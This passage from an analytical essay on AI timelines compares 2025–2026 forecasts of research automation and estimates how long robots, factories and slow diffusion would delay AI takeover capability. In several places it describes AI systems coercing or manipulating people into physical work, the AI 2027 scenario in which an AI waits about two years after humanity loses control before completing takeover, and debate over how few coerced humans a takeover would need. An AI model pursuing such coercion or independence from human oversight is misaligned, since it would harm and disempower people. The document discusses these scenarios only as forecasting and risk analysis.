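The true figure is probably in the upper half of this range. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gave Lifland's median for TED-AI as January 2035. His curve gives the AC less than a 60% chance of arriving by then. He must therefore have expected TED-AI to follow quickly in most cases where the AC came early.

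The result is a date for superintelligence, which could come before or after takeover capability. It was also unclear at the time whether the group's dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing down. In August 2026 the group clarified that the dates do not.

### Why the lag grew

In the spring of 2025, the group had expected a shorter lag. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that superintelligence would come about a year after a superhuman coder. They guessed how long each step would take human researchers without help from AI or additional computing power. They then divided that time by how much they expected AI to speed up the work, letting the speed-up grow during each step. Their dates assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

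| Step | Median time for humans alone | Speed-up from AI at the start | Median date of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 | July 2027 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 | November 2027 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 | April 2028 |

During the middle step, the speed-up rises from 25 to 250 times, so 19 years of human research take about four months. The estimates were very uncertain. The 80% range for ASI ran from June 2027 to after 2100, and the range for the last step ran from 2.4 years to a million years of human work.

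The lag grew partly because the starting milestone changed. The superhuman coder must run as 30 copies for every human researcher, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The AC only has to replace the human coders, so it comes earlier and leaves more progress to be made. But the new model also gives a longer median lag when both lags start from the superhuman coder, with a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

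The rest of the growth comes mainly from the doubling ratio. The ratio was about 0.7 in the old forecast, a value Kokotajlo and Lifland had roughly derived from their guess about the step from superhuman coder to SAR. The new model calculates it from separate estimates of how fast taste improves and how fast ideas get harder to find, which gives a median ratio of 1.2. In 38% of runs, better taste alone still makes each doubling faster than the last, and in 17% the ratio is below 0.7. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to its new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which is also one of the least certain inputs.

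In the new model, the company can also keep adding chips, which the old forecast did not allow. A run in which progress slows may take many decades to reach superintelligence without new chips, but it usually gets there sooner with them. So the new forecast assigns lower probabilities to both very short and very long lags than the old one.

In the model, early arrivals are strongly linked to short lags. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a doubling ratio below the old median, about twice the share among all runs. Part of the link comes from inputs that make automation more powerful both before and after that milestone. The rest comes from a correlation between coding and research taste that the modellers built in, so the model isn't independent evidence that early arrivals bring short lags.

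### METR's simpler model

The December model is hard to check because it has 33 parameters, and many of them are guesses. Thomas Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, uses eight. Kwa mainly objected that the December model depends too heavily on time horizon. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before, and changing it could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. The effect was smaller with Kokotajlo's inputs. Switching from accelerating to steady doubling, with his other inputs unchanged, delayed his AC by five years, to 2034.

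Kwa's model leaves out time horizon. Its central quantity is f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, and AI finishes its own share so fast that it never holds them up:

speed-up of human labour = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Automating half the tasks doubles what people get done, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Software then improves according to

rate of software improvement = (labour ÷ (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ × software^(1 − β)

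where α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better software and more chips raise f, which speeds up software again. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. The median run passes 99% automation in 2032, close to the AC dates that the larger model gave at the time. By 2035 most runs have 300 to 3,000 times the research output, even though Kwa assumed that AI never automates quite everything.

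Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. In his simulations, a later date requires both that automation increases slowly as AI improves and that ideas quickly get harder to find. The agreement between the two models is only moderately reassuring about the arrival date, because Kwa built his in about 15 hours, borrowed its structure from the AI Futures Model, and took his inputs from other forecasts and from asking around. He also doubted that anyone could test it on past data, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

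The simpler model doesn't test the lag. It treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so it leaves out the further acceleration that superhuman taste might bring. Kwa therefore offers it as a forecast of the AC or SAR, and says takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development far more efficient.

### Three revisions in 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because he was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

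In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reduced the dependence on time horizon that Kwa had criticised. It added two other ways to estimate when the AC will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028.

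All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found surprising and somewhat encouraging. But they had guessed the inputs to each method, and they admitted they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his inputs for it. The new medians for the AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

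The November revision was much larger. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at a 1.9-fold pace and that perhaps 80% of the extra 0.9 was due to AI. These estimates imply that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Under the August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets.

Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping the model and its inputs unchanged and selecting only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median selected run, the SAR arrives in February 2027. They also tried several simpler methods.

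| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Runs filtered for a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much research speed-up each gain on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if a software explosion occurs | Some time in 2027 |
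| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These results led all the authors to expect a SAR in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown, whereas in August even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. No SAR existed when they wrote, so a TED-AI arriving before 2028 would have to follow the SAR by less than 14 months. Each forecaster therefore gave a lag that short at least the same probability as TED-AI before 2028.

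The filtered date should be treated with caution because runs in which AI already speeds up research a lot also tend to have a fast takeoff, so the filter tends to select for both. The date also depends on which observations the runs have to match. When Lifland and colleagues added the requirement of a 1.2 speed-up in May 2026, the SAR arrived later, because the speed-up had grown more slowly in the remaining runs.

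The filter also treats an uncertain estimate as if it were a measurement. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace corresponds to a speed-up from AI of about 1.2 to 2.6 if AI's share is 80%. The model had given speed-ups below 1.7 a far higher probability. Someone who trusted the model should therefore suspect the true speed-up is somewhat below 1.7, which would make the SAR later.

The model is less trustworthy after giving such a low probability to what METR found. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusions. If the equations are wrong, the runs that happen to match November's figure may not predict what comes next. This makes the simpler methods more important, and nearly all of them give a date in 2027. However, they also rely heavily on data from one company, so they could share the same errors.

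In eleven months, Lifland went from expecting the AC in mid-2032 to expecting the more advanced SAR in 2027. Most of that change was the right response to new evidence. But readers should not treat the latest forecast as precise, since forecasts can move by five years in less than a year.

### How a deliberate delay enters

Since August, the forecasts have assumed that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects companies to hold back has to add the delay separately. The August version also began to simulate the leading company's training runs, which made adding a delay easier. A better algorithm now takes effect only once the company has trained a model with it. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely and lets the modellers test what happens when a company waits.

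At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Model, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks, and the company can apply everything it learns to the delayed training run.

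A waiting period stops a company from using each new model for AI research until some time has passed, so it directly weakens the feedback loop, and the delay recurs with every new model. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day waiting period. If it did so throughout takeoff, the AI Futures Model predicts that the SAR would arrive about two weeks later and TED-AI about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed for legislation, would delay the SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. This estimate assumes that the longer waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

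The waiting period thus postpones arrival and lengthens the lag. The 60-to-90-day case adds one and a half to three months between the SAR and TED-AI. Lifland stresses that these medians come from very wide distributions. They also depend on how strongly AI's help feeds back into research, the part of the model that had just failed to predict METR's result.

### From research skill to takeover

The model's equations describe an AI company's research and don't cover law, medicine, persuasion or military strategy, so the modellers convert research skill into general ability with a formula they call very rough. The formula hardly affects the dates for the AC and SAR, which concern only AI research, but it directly affects those for TED-AI and ASI. AI research is unusually easy for AI to practise, since most experiments run on computers and many results come quickly. If other skills improve more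 slowly, a SAR could exist for some time before AI surpasses experts in other fields, and the model would underestimate the lag.

Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on arrival. He thought the disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any single input, and he didn't expect much evidence within a year. One of his doubts was about the model's assumption that the supply of computing power limits research. Some experiments have to run one after another, which takes a long time even with plenty of chips.

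Halstead corrected for this in August. According to the AI Futures Project, he set a minimum of six months between the AC and TED-AI in a quarter of his runs, to allow for unknown steps that can't run in parallel. He also capped the lag at ten, five or two years in three-quarters of the runs, because AI should eventually speed up chip production. These are reasonable guesses, but they show how much of a forecaster's final lag can come from outside the simulation.

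None of the model's milestones corresponds to takeover capability. A reader who accepts Karnofsky's argument from numbers might use TED-AI, or even the SAR if its skills turn out to be general enough. Someone who thinks AI would need its own robots and factories has to add time after ASI, because the model doesn't simulate them. The group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, includes such a wait. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the scenario's intelligence explosion happens in 2027, but AI systems don't functionally control everything until about 2030, after years of building up machines in the physical world.

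## Cotra's self-sufficient AI population and the time to build robots and factories

The AI Futures Model stops at superintelligence, but Ajeya Cotra's preferred end milestone also includes the machines that would replace human workers. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed forecasting this milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, instead of AGI. Such a population is a set of AI systems, with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

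### What the population must maintain and build

To keep the AI population running, robots would constantly have to repair, and eventually replace, the power stations and buildings that its chips depend on. To grow, the population could at first make its code more efficient and fit more copies onto the same chips. Once those gains ran out, it would need more hardware. In Cotra's example in Planned Obsolescence, robots mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on the wafers with lithography machines, and build data centres and new power sources. In the longer term, the AI systems would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

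The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose AI could run a power station by itself but people still did the repairs. If those people died, the AI systems might not have enough robots to keep the grid running. Cotra thinks this dependence on deployment makes the milestone more useful, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations as soon as AI can do the work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

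Cotra ties the milestone to takeover because AI systems that killed every human before becoming self-sufficient would also end their own existence. Self-sufficiency is therefore a requirement for deliberate extinction, but AI systems could take over earlier and manipulate or coerce people into doing the physical work. A forecast that equates takeover with self-sufficiency may therefore give a date that is too late.

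In January 2026 Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten, by early 2036. She was forecasting the end milestone itself, so adding a lag would count the same years twice. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises an October 2025 interview in which she gave her view of the lag. She expected AI that beats the best humans at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. Such AI could use human labour to build robots, and within one to two years it might be running chip factories, doing repairs and gathering raw materials without people.

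Both forecasts came before METR's study of Anthropic, from which Cotra extrapolated to superintelligence by late 2027. If AI surpasses human experts that early, there will be far fewer robots and automated factories than in the early 2030s, so it would be harder for the AI population to become self-sufficient within two years.

### Years of technology per calendar year

Cotra also proposes a yardstick for the speed of takeoff. It takes the average pace of progress over the past 20 years in physical technologies such as chips, batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of that progress would happen in each calendar year once AI does all the scientists' thinking. The lag then follows from one division:

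lag = years of progress needed at the old pace ÷ years of progress per calendar year

Suppose, for illustration, that robots and automated chip plants good enough for self-sufficiency are 30 years away at the historical pace of progress. They would take 15 years if AI doubles that pace, three years if AI speeds it up 10 times, and about five weeks if AI speeds it up 300 times. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means three, the 30 years of progress in this example would take about one year.

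In the fast takeoff that Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence, physical technology hardly improves during the software explosion and then leaps ahead. In the slow takeoff, AI must first automate the production of its own hardware, so physical technology improves gradually and outsiders see signs of this even before AI can fully replace scientists. The difference matters militarily because if a six-month lead in AI becomes a centuries-long lead in weapons, whoever is ahead can probably impose their will on everyone else.

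The yardstick measures what AI knows how to build, not how many machines exist. AI could have an excellent design for a robot without having ten million robots. On the fast view, this difference hardly matters because the new technologies include tiny machines that copy themselves. On the slow view, the lag depends on how long it takes to build the factories and robots.

### From 60,000 robots to tens of millions

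Current robots are a weak starting point. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months since 2022. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to GDN Online. The firm expects around 60,000 for the whole of 2026 and half a million in 2030. That is about three doublings in four years, or one every 16 months, so the firm expects growth to slow a great deal.

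Forecasts in this market go out of date quickly. In April, TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) forecast that Chinese output would grow by at most 94% over the year. But global shipments nearly quadrupled in the first half, and Chinese companies made more than 97% of the robots shipped.

How long would it take to get from 60,000 humanoids a year to 10 million?

number of doublings = log₂(10,000,000 ÷ 60,000) ≈ 7.4

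This takes 3.7 years at six months per doubling, ending in early 2030, or 9.8 years at 16 months per doubling, ending in 2036. Self-sufficiency depends on the number of working robots, and Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are currently needed to sustain the world's AI systems. Accumulating 30 million robots would take roughly another year in both cases, ignoring those that wear out. The resulting dates of early 2031 and early 2037 happen to be close to Cotra's five-year and ten-year marks, though she didn't calculate hers from robot production.

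The six-month trend is unlikely to last without a breakthrough in robot capabilities. Denain and Rivière point out that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so buyers mainly want them for research and marketing. They therefore ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs and demand for them became nearly unlimited.

Wars provide the best precedents for speeding up production. American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it, or doubling every eight months. Growth in drone production increased much less during the war in Ukraine, from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year. Even with an urgent need and massive government funding, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor increased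 1.4- to 2.2-fold. Denain and Rivière calculate that a similar increase would make production of robot arms, wheeled robots and drones double every 10 to 16 months.

Building new factories causes the first delay. A humanoid robot factory needs about as much floor space per unit as a car factory, so making 10 million robots a year would take roughly twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. In China, a company with unlimited money might open such a plant in six to nine months, while in most Western countries it would take two years or more. Converting a car plant is quicker in those countries, as when Ford switched its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

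The supply of parts causes the second delay. Humanoids need precision reducers, which are gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current world output would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could raise this 10-fold to 30-fold in a few years if demand surged, because making reducers requires far less precision than making chips.

If the breakthrough came at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. If output reached 7.5 million a year by then, the middle of the plausible range, the world would have around 6 million humanoids. It would have 30 million in 2032 if output kept growing at the same rate, or in early 2034 if output stayed flat. That puts the robot part of the lag at about four to six years. The estimate assumes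 that ordinary people run the expansion and that robots don't help build robots.

Chip plants and power stations can take longer to build than robot factories. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. Two nuclear reactors at Vogtle in Georgia took about ten years each, though solar farms are much quicker to build. A self-sufficient AI population wouldn't have to wait for new plants if it could take over existing ones and keep them running. It would need new ones to grow, and eventually to replace worn-out chips.

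### The industrial explosion

Once robots can build robots and factories, those robots and factories can be used to build still more. This is called the industrial explosion, and several economists think automation alone would cause it. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth, whereas automating research alone might not.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how quickly robots and factories could be built. Factory owners today gain little from building more factories than they can staff, because nobody can manufacture workers. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock does about $5,000 of work a week, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. With robots that cheap, growth is limited by how quickly machines can make more machines.

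*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly an economy could double its output, using US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and data on the equipment each industry uses. For example, making steel takes ore, coal and electricity, making machinery takes steel, and building a steelworks takes machinery and concrete. John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. If that rate is g per year, output doubles every (ln 2)/g years. Binder finds that g is about 0.79 if factories run around the clock, as they might in an emergency, so output doubles every ten and a half months. At today's working hours, g is about 0.56 and output doubles every 15 months. Construction delays lengthen these times, but the doubling time stays below two years. An economy that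 consumed half its output would double every 20 months.

These rates apply to an economy already arranged for growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, and *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* finds that changing this takes several years. Electricity output, which Binder considers the best single measure of such an economy's size, would double in about four years and again in about two more. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year. This is close to what Denain and Rivière's scenario implies, although they worked from factories and parts and Binder from the whole economy.

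| Basis of the estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from 2022 to 2025 (Denain and Rivière) | Humanoid robots made per year | 6 months |
| Smart Analytics Global's forecast for 2026–2030 | Humanoid robots shipped per year | 16 months |
| US fighter planes in the Second World War | Planes made per year | 8 months |
| Wartime boost applied to established robot types (Denain and Rivière) | Robot arms, wheeled robots and drones made per year | 10–16 months |
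| Automated economy with US methods of 2017 (Binder) | All physical output | About a year, or under two with construction delays |
| Transition from today's economy (Binder) | Electricity output | 4 years, then 2 |

Binder's calculation is cautious in some ways. It assumes no new technology, no superintelligence and no redesign of processes that people built around human hands. But it also assumes that companies have already done the research needed for robot workers, and it covers chips in little detail. Readers of Part 1 objected that the most advanced chips could be the bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy would need, but admitted that he hadn't looked at the question in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector in the tables. This gap is serious for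 an AI population because a shortage of advanced chips would limit how many AI systems could run, even if it hardly slowed the growth of steel or electricity.

The industrial explosion also goes well beyond what self-sufficiency requires. To survive without people, AI systems need only a small but complete chain of mines, factories and power stations that works without human help. So Binder's dates for doubling the world's economy could be too late for self-sufficiency if the automated sector is complete from an early stage, or too early if it keeps depending on people for a few essential jobs.

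### The last jobs that need people

Those few jobs are at the centre of *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. Cotra repeats her view that self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, puts his median at 50 years, and thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

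Lee doubts that robot bodies are good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and human bodies heal and can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying, however clever its software. Even after someone builds a humanoid as good as a person, he expects that making hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable units will take 10 to 20 years. Six years ago he tried a sidewalk delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but it still hasn't, though the company has grown a lot.

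Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as she believes self-driving cars were. Binder agrees with her about hardware, pointing out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks. This is good evidence that the hardware can do many jobs, but weaker evidence about its durability, since a person was always available to repair the machine.

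They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know small things about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies have strong reasons to train AI on those jobs beforehand, and that highly capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger if automation has been going on for years than if superintelligence arrives suddenly.

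Lee expects automation to cover 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave a person to do the rest, such as loading parts or fixing a stuck machine. Binder argues that this hardly slows an industrial explosion. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because automation frees them from the other 19. His argument holds only while people are alive and willing to help. Without them, a single essential task that no robot can do would stop production. The last few percent of tasks could therefore delay self-sufficiency until many years after an industrial explosion.

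Takeover falls between the two, because it depends on how many people AI systems would still need and whether they could control them. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, and that this would become technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. He thinks such a society would need at least millions of people, working in mines and forests and on telephone lines around the world. Cotra thinks the number could fall to thousands, and that a few coerced people or willing defectors would then be a serious danger. Nobody has counted how many people the AI supply chain depends on, though it could be done.

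### Superintelligent managers and slow experiments

Denain, Rivière and Binder all leave out superintelligence. It might shorten the wait by directing human workers far better than human managers do, finding substitutes for scarce parts, converting existing factories and designing machines that are easier for robots to make. Wartime production rose quickly even under ordinary managers who had to plan on paper. Cotra also thinks AI might bypass conventional robots by directing laboratory work to create small, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. The robot figures would then not apply, and the lag could be months.

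Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks such a technology could take decades to develop. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an "embodied bottleneck" that might keep intelligence alone from being enough. AI can propose a new physical law or biological mechanism at digital speed, but someone has to test it in the real world. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects can move only so fast, and new organisms and weather systems are too complex to simulate precisely for long.

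Genewein and colleagues say the bottleneck would apply if today's AI can only recombine ideas that people have already had, and if superintelligence requires forming new ones from raw observations. Progress from AGI to superintelligence might then go at the speed of experimental science. Even so, they think large groups of AI systems might together become superintelligent. Elsewhere in the report, they say AI can't arbitrarily speed up physical work such as making better chips, a limit that doesn't depend on those conditions.

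The embodied bottleneck is a much stronger objection to self-copying machines than to robots. Nobody knows how to build self-copying machines, so AI would have to run many experiments, some of which would depend on the results of earlier ones. AI could choose better experiments and run thousands at once, but it would still have to wait for each step to finish. Robots and factories mostly use known science. Building them takes time because concrete has to be poured, equipment installed and parts delivered, but good management can shorten this considerably. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years.

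Hardware could also delay superintelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines physical headroom as the computing power available when software is good enough for AGI, divided by the computing power AGI requires. With an assumed headroom of 2, AGI arrives on time but hardware becomes the limit before superintelligence. With an assumed headroom of 0.75, AGI and superintelligence both arrive late. If we also assume that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, then with a headroom of 2 the supply must grow 50-fold after AGI. That takes about four years at the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. Davidson would point out that better algorithms could reduce the hundredfold requirement.

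Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that in *AI 2027*, humanity has lost control by the end of 2027. The AI then waits about two years to complete its takeover, because it loses little by waiting and wants to make sure its industrial base can run without people. He doesn't feel strongly about the exact timing, so the two-year gap is weak evidence about how quickly such a base could be built.

### A range for the physical lag

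A rough calculation shows how much time superintelligent management could save. It uses Denain and Rivière's figure of 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 and assumes that the first new factories take seven months to build. If production then doubles every three months, twice as fast as the recent trend, there are 30 million robots a little under three years after the start. If AI systems need only 3 million, it takes about two years. Needing 90% fewer robots saves less than a year because most of the robots are built during the last few doublings.

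Two to six years therefore seems a reasonable range for the robot route, counted from when AI can do all cognitive work and control robots well. The low end requires superintelligent management and cooperative human workers, and the high end is roughly how long people would need by themselves in an emergency. The range doesn't include the problems Lee raises with hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge, which could add a decade or more. Slow adoption by organisations, the subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, would add more time. Self-copying machines could bring the lag below two years, but there is no evidence for estimating how likely that is.

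The range also depends on when AGI arrives. If humanoid production keeps doubling every 16 months, it will reach about 2.3 million a year by mid-2033. Reaching that rate from the 2026 level would take about three years even in an emergency, but if AGI arrived in 2033, that build-up would already have happened. If takeover requires robots, an AGI that arrives in 2027 or 2028 should therefore have a longer physical lag than one that arrives in the 2030s. Software arguments lead to the opposite expectation, that early arrivals go with short lags.

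## Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could do every job needed to keep itself running. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what happens after AI can do a job. They think organisations may need decades to hand the work over. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which became the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*.

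Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, under human control and at a pace set by human institutions. This is their median expectation, and they attach no probabilities to it. A normal technology can still have large effects. They count electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did.

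Narayanan and Kapoor's lag runs from when AI becomes able to do a kind of work to when that ability has transformed the economy. In one sense, this period has already begun. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference), Narayanan agrees that AGI is here if the term means AI capable enough to transform the economy once organisations have adapted. But the lag in T = A + L ends at takeover capability, not a transformed economy, so their estimate of decades can't be used directly as L.

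### Four stages

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates AI methods, such as language models, from applications, the products that companies build on them. Adoption is the decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of a technology from its invention into use across organisations and the economy. In later talks, including the one behind his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides this spread into early adoption and adaptation, which gives four stages.

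| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same approach |
| Applications | Coding agents | Products are less reliable than the models' test scores suggest |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to work with agents | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Companies reorganise, perhaps writing their own software for each team | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

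Better models directly speed up only the first stage. Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades, and in July 2026 he said it had not really started, even in software.

Poor reliability is one reason products lag behind models. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, and a company could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably on three in ten attempts at any task, so someone would have to check everything. Narayanan's team measured about a dozen aspects of reliability, including whether agents can tell when they have made a mistake. Over 24 months, models from three leading companies became much more accurate but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. Poor reliability would also hinder a takeover, since a plan with many steps can fail at any of them.

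Other limits lie outside the AI system. Professionals know things nobody has written down, and regulations forbid some uses of AI that would already be productive. A new drug needs clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of people. Narayanan thinks slow adoption can also slow the first stage, because AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

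Even where people adopt AI quickly, it may speed up only part of the job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI did the coding and debugging instantly and changed nothing else, the whole job would go 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as fast.

### How long factories took to electrify

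Narayanan's main historical example is the factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. The early dates come from *Power, Progress & Parallel*, a history on a personal blog, and the last one comes from a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*.

- **1860s:** Werner von Siemens developed a dynamo that made it affordable to generate electricity on a large scale.
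- **1888:** Nikola Tesla's induction motor could run on current sent over long distances.
- **1890s:** Factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. For about a decade, almost nothing else changed.
- **1920s:** Factories finally became much more productive.

Between the last two dates, manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. *AI’s three stage revolution* explains that they no longer had to line machines up along a shaft and could arrange them to suit the flow of materials. Manufacturers also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

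Narayanan says this reorganisation took 40 years, which fits counting from the motors of the 1880s. Counting from the dynamo gives about 60 years, and counting from the first electric factories gives about 30. So the lag depends on the starting milestone, even in a case that ended a century ago.

Some of those years don't apply to AI. According to the consultancy McKinsey, early factories struggled to get enough power and were later limited by the grid. A company can start using a new AI model on the day of its release. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept this difference but think it speeds up diffusion only slightly, because learning and reorganisation take most of the time.

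The comparison also gets weaker as AI gets more capable. Unlike a motor, AGI could plan a company's reorganisation, write the new procedures and train the staff. It could also fill an existing job, as a new employee does, before anyone redesigns the work. Narayanan doubts that AI agents will be "drop-in" workers, because factory owners were disappointed when they simply swapped the engine for a motor. His doubt is reasonable for today's agents, but AI that needs a redesigned workplace before it can match a professional is not yet AGI in the strict sense.

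Steam was also slow to affect the economy. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain gained little from steam until after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. One reason is that steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy, so even rapid change within them hardly affected national productivity. AI could likewise change a few industries completely while national statistics look normal for years, and those few industries could be enough for takeover capability.

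### Many users, little of the work

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much work they give it. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures from 2024 and 2025 show a large gap between the two.

| Group | Broad measure of use | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2024 | 40% use generative AI | AI assists with 0.5–3.5% of work hours |
| US doctors, 2024 | A majority use AI | About 12% ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023 |
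| ChatGPT users, 2025 | Hundreds of millions of people | Fewer than 1% used a "thinking" model on a given day, almost a year after the first release |

Even the share of work hours spent using AI overstates how much work people had handed over, because they were working during those hours too. Narayanan estimates that AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the share of hours spent using AI, so an hour of work with AI produced about as much as an hour and a quarter without it. By this measure, AI was contributing less than 1% of the country's work.

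Growth in users can also mislead. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number had apparently only doubled to 200 million a year later. The first users were curious people trying it out, and two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work.

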